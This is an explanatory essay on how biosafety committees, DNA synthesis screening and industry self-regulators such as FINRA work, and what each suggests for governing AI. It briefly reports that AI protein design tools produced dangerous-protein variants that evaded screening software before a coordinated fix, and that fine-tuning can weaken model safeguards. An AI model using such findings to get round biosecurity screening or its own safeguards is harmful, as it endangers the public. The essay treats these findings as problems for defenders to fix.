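In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this approach into the NIH Guidelines. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

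At a level of biological containment called EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory. But a litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so up to 10,000 of them might still do so. Scientists therefore used physical containment as well.

Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, partly because the Guidelines worked well, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

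The scientists who made these rules also had an interest in avoiding stricter ones. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Their system mainly guarded against accidents. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) argues that participants at the meeting would have understood the threat of biological weapons better if Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against such weapons, had been there.

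### How a biosafety committee works

The Guidelines leave most daily supervision to institutional biosafety committees, which universities, hospitals and companies set up for themselves. Suppose a biologist wants to use a modified virus to carry a gene into mice:

1. The biologist assesses the risks and proposes a level of containment.
2. The committee checks that assessment, along with the laboratory's equipment, the staff's training and the plans for dealing with a spill.
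3. The committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses. Members who work on the project cannot take part in the decision.
4. If the committee wants to allow a lower level of containment than the Guidelines set, it must ask NIH.
5. If something goes wrong, the institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.

A committee needs at least five members who together have the relevant expertise. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The institution appoints these outsiders and its own people can outvote them, so their main power is to ask questions that colleagues might not ask one another.

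The Guidelines are not law, but NIH enforces them through research funding. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of its grant terms, applies them to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for this kind of work, including projects funded by others. A university with $200 million in NIH grants would be foolish to risk them for one unapproved experiment worth $500,000. Companies that take no federal money do not face this pressure.

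### The Cambridge review board

In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting about plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the notice appeared among a local newspaper's classified advertisements and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, one level below the most secure, and several of its biologists objected. After a weekly newspaper put the dispute on its cover, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with Harvard, called hearings. He asked whether such work would be safer in an isolated part of the country than in one of its most densely populated cities.

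That summer the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had helped to raise the alarm. The council also voted to create a review board. In a letter to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided and few lacked firm opinions (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a mixture of supporters and opponents would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. The board's nine residents, none of whom did scientific research, included a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

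The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans. Its members met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

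Vellucci still wanted a ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the mayor's amendment failed. Vellucci then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the federal system in several ways:

| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
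|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Institutions with NIH funding for such work | Everyone doing such work in the city |
| Experiments needing more than P3 and EK2 | Some allowed, under stricter containment | Forbidden |
| Who oversaw the institutions' committees | NIH | A city committee that could visit laboratories |
| Penalty | Loss of NIH funding | $200 a day, and possible closure |

The ordinance also required each university's committee to include a community representative approved by the city. Laboratories had to investigate unusual illnesses among their workers and, as far as the technology allowed, check whether the altered bacteria were living in workers' bodies. The city committee had to give staff a way to report violations directly. Harvard could easily have afforded the fines, which would have totaled $73,000 for a full year of violations, but the city's power to close a laboratory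 was a serious threat.

Cambridge banned the most dangerous class of recombinant DNA experiment and supervised the rest, although people often remember the city for choosing oversight instead of a ban.

Scientists who praised the board's work included Meselson, who supported the research, and the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed it (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*). But the rules slowed some research. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed (Scheffler). Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

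The board settled the dispute within about six months, on terms that even the mayor voted for. The ordinance's effect on public health is less clear. Nobody can show that it prevented an illness, and there may have been little to prevent, since recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its critics feared.

### Why companies came to want local rules

When the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a laboratory in 1980, the city's oversight had nearly collapsed. Scheffler found that the city committee had lost too many members to function, and that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Biogen had no NIH funding and could have taken advantage of the lapse, but it helped to revive the rules instead. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected to a full permit review every year, because a review might have closed a plant after the company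 had spent millions on it, and the council settled for annual inspections. The council passed the new ordinance 8 to 1 in 1981, with Vellucci against, and made companies share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

Biogen preferred strict rules to unpredictable ones. Another young company, Genetics Institute, tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city considered banning the technique, and the company gave up. It met more opposition in Boston before settling in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approvals, which gave companies another reason to comply.

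The city also got answers when something went wrong. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials.

By 2024 about 90 communities in Greater Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's ordinance unexpectedly created a good environment for business and helped to anchor the industry there. The rules clearly did not drive it away. But Biogen stressed in internal documents how important it was to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry also flourished around San Francisco, where companies favoured lenient towns. Cambridge might have done just as well with weaker rules.

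As the rules spread, residents lost some of their say in them. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, promoted a model ordinance that left approvals to local health boards rather than public hearings. From 2009 it rated communities from bronze to platinum, and the easiest way to earn platinum was to pass an ordinance like Cambridge's. Health boards still answer to the public, but an industry that drafts the rules and rates the towns that adopt them has a lot of influence over the boards that supervise it.

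### What outsiders found when they checked

A biosafety committee can be formally established and still do very little. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of American institutions for their committees' minutes. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that seldom or never met and others that refused to release their minutes. The group was looking for failures and may have overstated how common they were, but a committee that cannot produce minutes has a problem regardless of the group's motives.

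In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it to the federal government, although the law required it to. The Sunshine Project's later requests uncovered the infection. After the group exposed the case in 2007, federal officials suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. A few campaigners with no legal authority had revealed a case that the official system missed, but only the government could impose the penalty.

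Committees also depend on people admitting mistakes. In 2022 the news site The Intercept published an investigation based on more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents. In one case, a graduate student in St. Louis pricked a finger while working with a modified chikungunya virus, told nobody at first and became ill days later.

These cases show how oversight fails, but nobody has measured how many accidents the committees prevent. NIH has relied partly on institutions to assess themselves, for example with its checklist *IBC Self Assessment* (2014). When it began a review of the whole system in September 2025, NIH suggested that institutions consider whether their biosafety committees get as much support as the committees for research on people and animals. Outside members also need help, and Cambridge has held training sessions on their role, including a mock committee meeting, according to the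 Cambridge Public Health Department's *2023 Cambridge Biosafety Forum* (2023).

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025 NIH has posted the committees' membership lists, which institutions already had to file with it, according to the CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Institutions must publish the minutes of new meetings themselves, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Anyone can now do part of what the Sunshine Project did without sending requests.

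In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the committees' work from recombinant DNA to other biological hazards, including naturally occurring germs that cause human disease. Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours and post incident reports online, even for many minor accidents. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH would not use those reports to punish them unless someone had been infected or something had escaped. This confidential reporting resembles the AI incident exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed, but it would supplement compulsory reporting.

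Committees would keep their two outside members. But one member or a small group could approve many low-risk projects without a full meeting, which the current rules forbid, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). This would leave more time for riskier projects, but community representatives would see some projects only after they were approved. NIH took comments until October 19 and had planned to publish the final policy in the fall, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026).

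Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993), if NIH ever abolishes its Guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. Local laboratories could therefore have to follow both the new policy and the old Guidelines, which differ in what they cover. For example, the new policy would drop genetically modified plants.

The federal government has also adopted a partial ban. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. Doubtful cases pass through several reviewers:

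1. Scientists declare in writing whether their project might qualify.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps to write an assessment of its risks and benefits.
3. A single national review body examines the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

The national body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. At the maximum rate, someone who filed a false declaration every year would have a 68 percent chance of being audited within four years. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

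The policy only encourages institutions to put local residents on these committees, and institutions without federal money don't have to follow it. Some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make the rules harder to understand, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Like Cambridge in 1977, the government has banned the work it considers most dangerous and left committees to supervise the rest.

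### Community laboratories and iGEM

Some biologists work outside these institutions. Community laboratories let hobbyists, artists and students share equipment for a fee. One of the earliest, Genspace, opened in New York in 2010. These laboratories usually receive no NIH funding, so they mostly write their own rules. They typically train new members, ask them to explain their projects before starting, and allow only organisms that do not make healthy adults ill. In 2011 groups in Europe and North America drew up codes of ethics that called for safety, openness and peaceful purposes.

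The managers can enforce these rules because members need the equipment and work where others can see them. A 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that only 8 percent of do-it-yourself biologists worked exclusively at home. The FBI has also held meetings with these groups to build trust and encourage them to report suspicious behaviour.

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, supervises student teams around the world that spend months engineering organisms and then present the results. Teams must describe their safety precautions and get permission to use organisms or genetic parts outside a list that iGEM considers low-risk. They may not release modified organisms from the laboratory, and iGEM can disqualify teams that break its rules. The threat of disqualification is a good incentive for students who want a medal, but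 it doesn't affect people who don't enter.

No outbreak is known to have come from a community laboratory or an iGEM team. That is encouraging, but no general rule requires community laboratories to report accidents, and most of them avoid dangerous organisms in the first place. The best-known problems have come from elsewhere. In 2017 German officials found potentially harmful bacteria in home gene-editing kits from The Odin, an American company. That same year its founder, Josiah Zayner, injected himself with gene-editing material at a conference. No committee could have stopped him, because he was not asking for anyone's money or equipment.

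### Addresses, funders and supplies

AI developers have some of the features that made laboratories governable. People who download their models often have none of them.

| | University laboratory | Community laboratory | AI developer before release | Person with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Who can withdraw money | Government agencies and other funders | Members and donors | Investors and customers | Often nobody |
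| What they need | Organisms, DNA, equipment | Organisms, DNA, equipment | Large numbers of chips | A computer, owned or rented |
| Who might notice misuse | Colleagues and the committee | Other members | Employees | Often nobody |

A committee like Cambridge's could review a model before release, while the developer still has the only copy. It could inspect the tests and hear from outside experts and from staff who thought the company was hiding something. But the neighbours of an AI company are no more likely than anyone else to suffer from its models, so a city has a weaker claim to decide for everyone. The company could also move, or release the model from another office. Biogen accepted Cambridge's rules because it wanted to be near two universities, and a developer would need an equally good reason to stay.

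Biologists also had a personal reason to follow the rules, as Ostrom's farmers did, because a biologist who handled dangerous bacteria carelessly was likely to be the first person infected. Someone who uses a model to attack strangers has no such reason. Biosafety committees have long dealt with careless people but have much less experience with malicious ones.

Even the federal policy of July 2026 does not restrict most computer work. Scientists may use software to design a new germ, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but a federally funded plan to make a dangerous one falls under the policy. The government thus chose to regulate the step from design to living organism. People who want to take that step need physical materials, and companies that sell DNA can check their orders.

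### Committees that review AI

Some universities, hospitals and public bodies now have committees that review AI projects. They decide how their own institutions use or study AI, but have no authority over which models developers publish.

Stanford University copied the link between review and funding. Since 2020, researchers who want certain AI grants from the university have had to describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. They receive the money only after a faculty panel is satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the first year, which covered 41 proposals, in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project. That shows the panel was more than a formality, but self-reports cannot measure how much harm it prevented.

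Duke University's health system has a committee that reviews prediction software before and after doctors start using it. Many hospitals do less. Paige Nong and colleagues found in a 2025 article in Health Affairs that 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

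Amsterdam wanted to use an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and consulted a council whose lay members included people who received benefits. The council objected, but it could only advise, and the city went ahead with a trial in 2023. The trial showed that the council had been right to worry. Although officials had worked hard to remove bias from the algorithm, it was biased in new ways and no better than the existing method, so the city dropped it.

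## Checks by suppliers: the record of DNA synthesis

A biosafety committee reviews only its own institution's work, but a company that makes DNA to order sells to many institutions and can refuse any customer. The largest such companies have voluntarily checked their orders since the late 2000s to keep dangerous genetic material from people who should not have it. Cloud companies could do something similar for AI, because they rent out the computing power that large models need.

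### How a company screens an order

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence of letters, each standing for one of the four chemical units (nucleotides) in DNA, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. But in 2002 scientists built poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, which prompted private groups to start working on safeguards (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Four years later, a Guardian journalist had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*).

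Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 organisations, mostly suppliers, and found that their checks usually follow the same steps:

1. The company verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for DNA.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If the best match is a dangerous sequence, a member of staff reviews the order.
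4. The company asks the customer about the purpose of the work, the laboratory's safety procedures and any export licence the order needs.
5. The company fills or refuses the order, and nearly always keeps the records for at least eight years.

Many flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine developers need material from dangerous viruses. The software can find these orders, but only the customer check can establish whether the buyer has a good reason. None of the companies let even trusted customers order whatever dangerous sequence they liked.

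### A voluntary standard

In 2009 several of the largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members follow a common screening protocol and share a database of regulated pathogens. They promise to supply genes from those pathogens only to government laboratories, universities, nonprofit research institutions and companies doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. Berman puts the membership at 36 companies with about 80 percent of the market.

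The group's market share is large for a voluntary one, but it mostly measures how many ordinary orders are checked. Someone planning misuse can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening process that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but many operate in countries that have never made rules on screening.

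The consortium also requires little of its members after they join. It tests their screening on entry but does not require another test. Its system for warning other members about suspicious orders is optional, and only one member mentioned it to Kane and Parker unprompted. Only four of the organisations interviewed were certain that their procedures called for reporting such orders to the FBI. Companies with something to hide were probably less willing to be interviewed, so practice across the industry may well be worse.

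### Why careful companies lose business

Screening software flags about 5 percent of orders, and reviewing one flag can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. A company that receives 10,000 orders a month and spends three hours on each flag would need 1,500 hours of expert work a month, or about nine full-time employees. A competitor that skips the checks saves those salaries and ships sooner.

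This is free riding, because the competitor benefits from the industry's good reputation without contributing to it. The burden also grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of reviewing an order does not fall with its price. Small companies have the most trouble absorbing this cost. Sharing information would help, but suppliers usually promise to keep customers' sequences confidential, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out.

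Many of the companies that screen therefore want the law to require all suppliers to do so. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told a Senate committee that the IGSC had asked Congress to regulate its industry (Esvelt, 2024, in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, which was announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Compulsory screening would serve the manufacturers' own interests, but we should also expect them to support it if suppliers that don't screen really are undercutting them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that compulsory rules could entrench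 the big companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

### Two tests of the system

In an exercise reported in 2024, Esvelt's team at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered genetic material of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them legally shipped it even though the buyer had no legitimate need for it.

Membership of the IGSC made almost no difference. Zakaria and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 members in the test filled the order, which means that 24 of the 25 other companies did too. The difference between 92 and 96 percent is not significant in so small a group. The exercise tested only one kind of order and did not test whether the buyer could have produced a virus. Still, it is strong evidence that a company can follow a respectable protocol and miss an order that the protocol is meant to stop. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports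 that its team had a short piece of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office in 2025 and was asked no questions.

The other test examined the screening software. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening programs did not reliably detect. The Microsoft-led team repaired the programs with their makers before publishing. According to GlobalSpec, the repaired programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. The variants were only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. Later tests found that the repaired programs still varied in quality.

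Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the repair went out to DNA companies around the world. This is a good example of coordinated disclosure, because the people who had the faulty software wanted to fix it. But better software would not have fixed everything that went wrong in 2024. Companies also have to check who their customers are and be willing to turn down orders.

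### What the rules now require

The United States replaced its earlier screening framework on November 5, 2026. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and report flagged orders.

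| | Status in late 2026 | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In force in stages until October 2027 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose federal funding for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue |

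Under export controls in all three places, a supplier usually needs a licence to ship abroad any genetic material from a listed pathogen, so it also has to check its foreign orders for such material.

Like the rules for biosafety committees, the American policy depends on federal research funding, so it doesn't bind those who receive none. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers all suppliers. It also points out that NIST's new duties depend on money Congress may not provide.

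The policy could still have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. A foreign company that wants the federally funded part of that market will have to meet American standards, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers.

### Ten suppliers and one buyer

Suppose there are ten suppliers, and each independently stops a bad order 95 percent of the time. A buyer refused by one supplier can try another. The chance that all ten stop the order is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so a buyer who tries them all succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

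If suppliers shared alerts and each refused anyone whom another had already refused, the buyer would have to succeed at the first attempt, and the chance of success would fall to 5 percent. Real alerts would work less well, since a buyer might use another name. If suppliers missed a flagged buyer 1 percent of the time, the chance would be 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.99⁹), or about 13 percent.

| Arrangement | Buyer's chance of success |
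|---|---|
| Two of the ten suppliers do not screen, with or without alerts | 100 percent |
| All ten screen, without alerts | 40 percent |
| All ten screen, with imperfect alerts | 13 percent |
| All ten screen, with perfect alerts | 5 percent |

A legal duty on every supplier takes us from the first row to the second, and alerts provide the remaining improvement. Alerts alone don't stop a buyer who reaches a supplier that ignores them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. At exactly 80 percent, a buyer who picked ten suppliers at random would have an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one that didn't screen both. Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers are lax, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a list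 of approved suppliers.

The calculation assumes that the suppliers' mistakes are independent. If all ten used the same software and missed the same orders, trying ten would be no better than trying one, and the buyer's chance of success would be 5 percent even without alerts. Shared mistakes weakened the system of five key holders because a harmful application needed several wrong approvals, but here they lower the buyer's chance because a DNA buyer needs only one.

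The 95 percent figure is also generous, since suppliers stopped only about 5 percent of the orders in the 2024 exercise. At that rate, most buyers succeed on the first attempt, leaving no refusal for suppliers to share. Alerts become valuable only after the individual checks improve. Repeated attempts then become dangerous for the buyer, because each refusal can also alert the police. Under the new American policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

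### Customer checks by cloud companies

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies check their largest AI customers much as banks check people who open accounts. A company would verify who was renting large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs.

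These proposals are better suited to finding people who secretly train a powerful model than people who misuse a finished one. Misuse takes much less computing power than training, so a check for misuse would have to cover small customers too. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom misuse models. If its check flags 95 percent of the misusers and 5 percent of everyone else, staff must review about 50,000 customers to find 95 misusers, or roughly 530 customers for each misuser found.

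A cloud company also learns less from an order than a DNA company does. An expert can get some idea of what a DNA product could do from its sequence, but a rented chip could run almost anything, and even knowing which model a customer is running does not reveal what the model is being used for. The company could learn more by reading every request, but that would seriously compromise privacy. The most practical check is therefore on the model.

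### A registry of cleared models

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a check of this kind as part of a larger plan for an industry body under government supervision. It is meant mainly for foreign open-weight models, whose developers have little reason to follow American rules:

1. A government supervisor tests an open-weight model at public expense.
2. If the model passes, the supervisor adds it to a registry, and American companies may deploy it.
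3. If it fails, someone can propose a repair and pay for another test.
4. Each company that deploys a registered model declares, under penalty, that it has not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

The registry would avoid two problems that DNA suppliers have had. Every domestic host would have the same duty, so a careless one could not legally undercut the others. The public would pay for the first test, so small hosts would not each need their own experts.

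A registry would also be stricter than it first appears, because companies could not deploy a model until it passed a test, whereas the threshold bans that MacCarthy and others propose forbid a model only if it fails one. If testing took four months, American companies would always be using open models at least four months old. The supervisor could limit the delay by testing the most popular models first and setting a deadline for decisions.

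The declaration in step 4 is the weakest part. A host can check that an unmodified file matches the registered one, but companies often fine-tune models for tasks such as answering customers' questions about insurance. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. A company could therefore make a false declaration without knowing it, unless it retested the model after fine-tuning.

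Thomas admits that no scheme will stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model, but argues that rules for businesses would still cover most of the use and much of the risk. Thomas is probably right about accidents, such as a company's AI agent damaging other people's systems. The argument is less convincing about deliberate crime, for the reason Amodei gave against banning foreign models.

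### Models on privately owned hardware

No customer check or registry of hosts applies to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. DNA suppliers have a similar problem with benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the new American policy, new machines must block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the policy does not cover the many machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article on reporting by Science). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require them to.

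The owner of an old synthesiser still needs chemicals to run it. Some manufacturers told Kane and Parker that they would be the only suppliers of chemicals for their machines, which would give the manufacturers some control after the sale. A computer needs only electricity, so its manufacturer has no such control unless it builds checks into the chips.

For biological weapons, a check on supplies can work even when nobody can check the model. A person who gets dangerous instructions from a model at home still needs biological material, and may have to order DNA from a company that screens its orders. This screening applies equally to users of open models, closed models and textbooks. Gronvall notes that it cannot be the only defence, because there are other ways to alter organisms, and she would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation. Hacking has no equivalent check, because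 someone who uses a model to break into a company's network needs only the model and an internet connection.

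## Industry bodies that police their own members

Since checks on supplies do little against hacking, much depends on what developers do before they release a model. In 2026 the largest American developers began planning an industry body to set rules for that stage. Most of the plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have also policed themselves, under different arrangements and with very different results.

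### How FINRA works

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and let stock exchanges go on governing themselves under its supervision. FINRA does the same for brokers. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A new brokerage firm would deal with it like this:

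1. Membership: the firm must join FINRA before it can trade for the public.
2. Fees: the firm and its competitors pay for FINRA, so it does not need money from Congress.
3. Rules: FINRA drafts a rule and the public comments on it, but it takes effect only if the SEC approves, which often takes a few months. Minor changes apply at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.
4. Examination: FINRA's staff inspect the firm and investigate suspected violations.
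5. Penalties: FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm has to leave the business.
6. Appeal: the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Compulsory membership matters most for AI because it deals with free riding. Suppose there are five developers, and one that delays a release for safety tests loses $100 million in sales to rivals that don't wait. Its tests make a scandal less likely, which is worth $10 million to each of the five, so a developer that tests alone ends up $90 million worse off. If all five test, nobody gains customers by rushing, and the delay might cost each of them only $20 million. The five sets of tests are worth $50 million to each developer, so each ends up $30 million better off. But a developer that skips its tests while the other four do theirs ends up at least $40 million better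 off, so an agreement to test will collapse unless somebody can punish developers that break it.

Thomas argues that AI companies are already in this position. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in keeping it unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its testing.

### Where FINRA has fallen short

Compulsory rules are only useful if the organisation enforces them against its own members. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange rarely quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop the practice, and the SEC made it give the public more seats on its board. Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm and had once helped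 govern the predecessor. The SEC also missed his fraud despite repeated warnings, so direct government supervision would not necessarily have caught him.

More recent evidence suggests that FINRA is lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers thought at least 13 brokerages deserved the label. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

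Brokers often stay in the industry after being caught in misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. The economists could measure this because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which is an advantage over an industry that keeps them private.

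### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member of the association had to promise to follow the programme's codes on matters such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. At first, members assessed their own progress without outside inspection, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

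Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that companies could use the programme's reputation to hide poor performance, since membership required little of them.

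Later research made the programme look worse on pollution and much better on accidents. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. In a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. Companies choose whether to join, so both results depend on how well the statistics correct for other differences between members and non-members. The contrast makes sense, though, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Stern's warning about groups that can shift harm onto outsiders also applies here.

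Criticism of the programme led the association to require outside certification from the mid-2000s. Auditors now check that each member has a working system for managing health, safety and the environment. This makes it harder for a company to join and do nothing, but a company can record its pollution very well without reducing it. The effect of certification on members' emissions is less clear. Research on ISO 14001, an international standard with similar outside audits, is more encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants cut their toxic emissions more than others did, although careful companies may also have been keener to get certified.

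### Peer inspection in nuclear power

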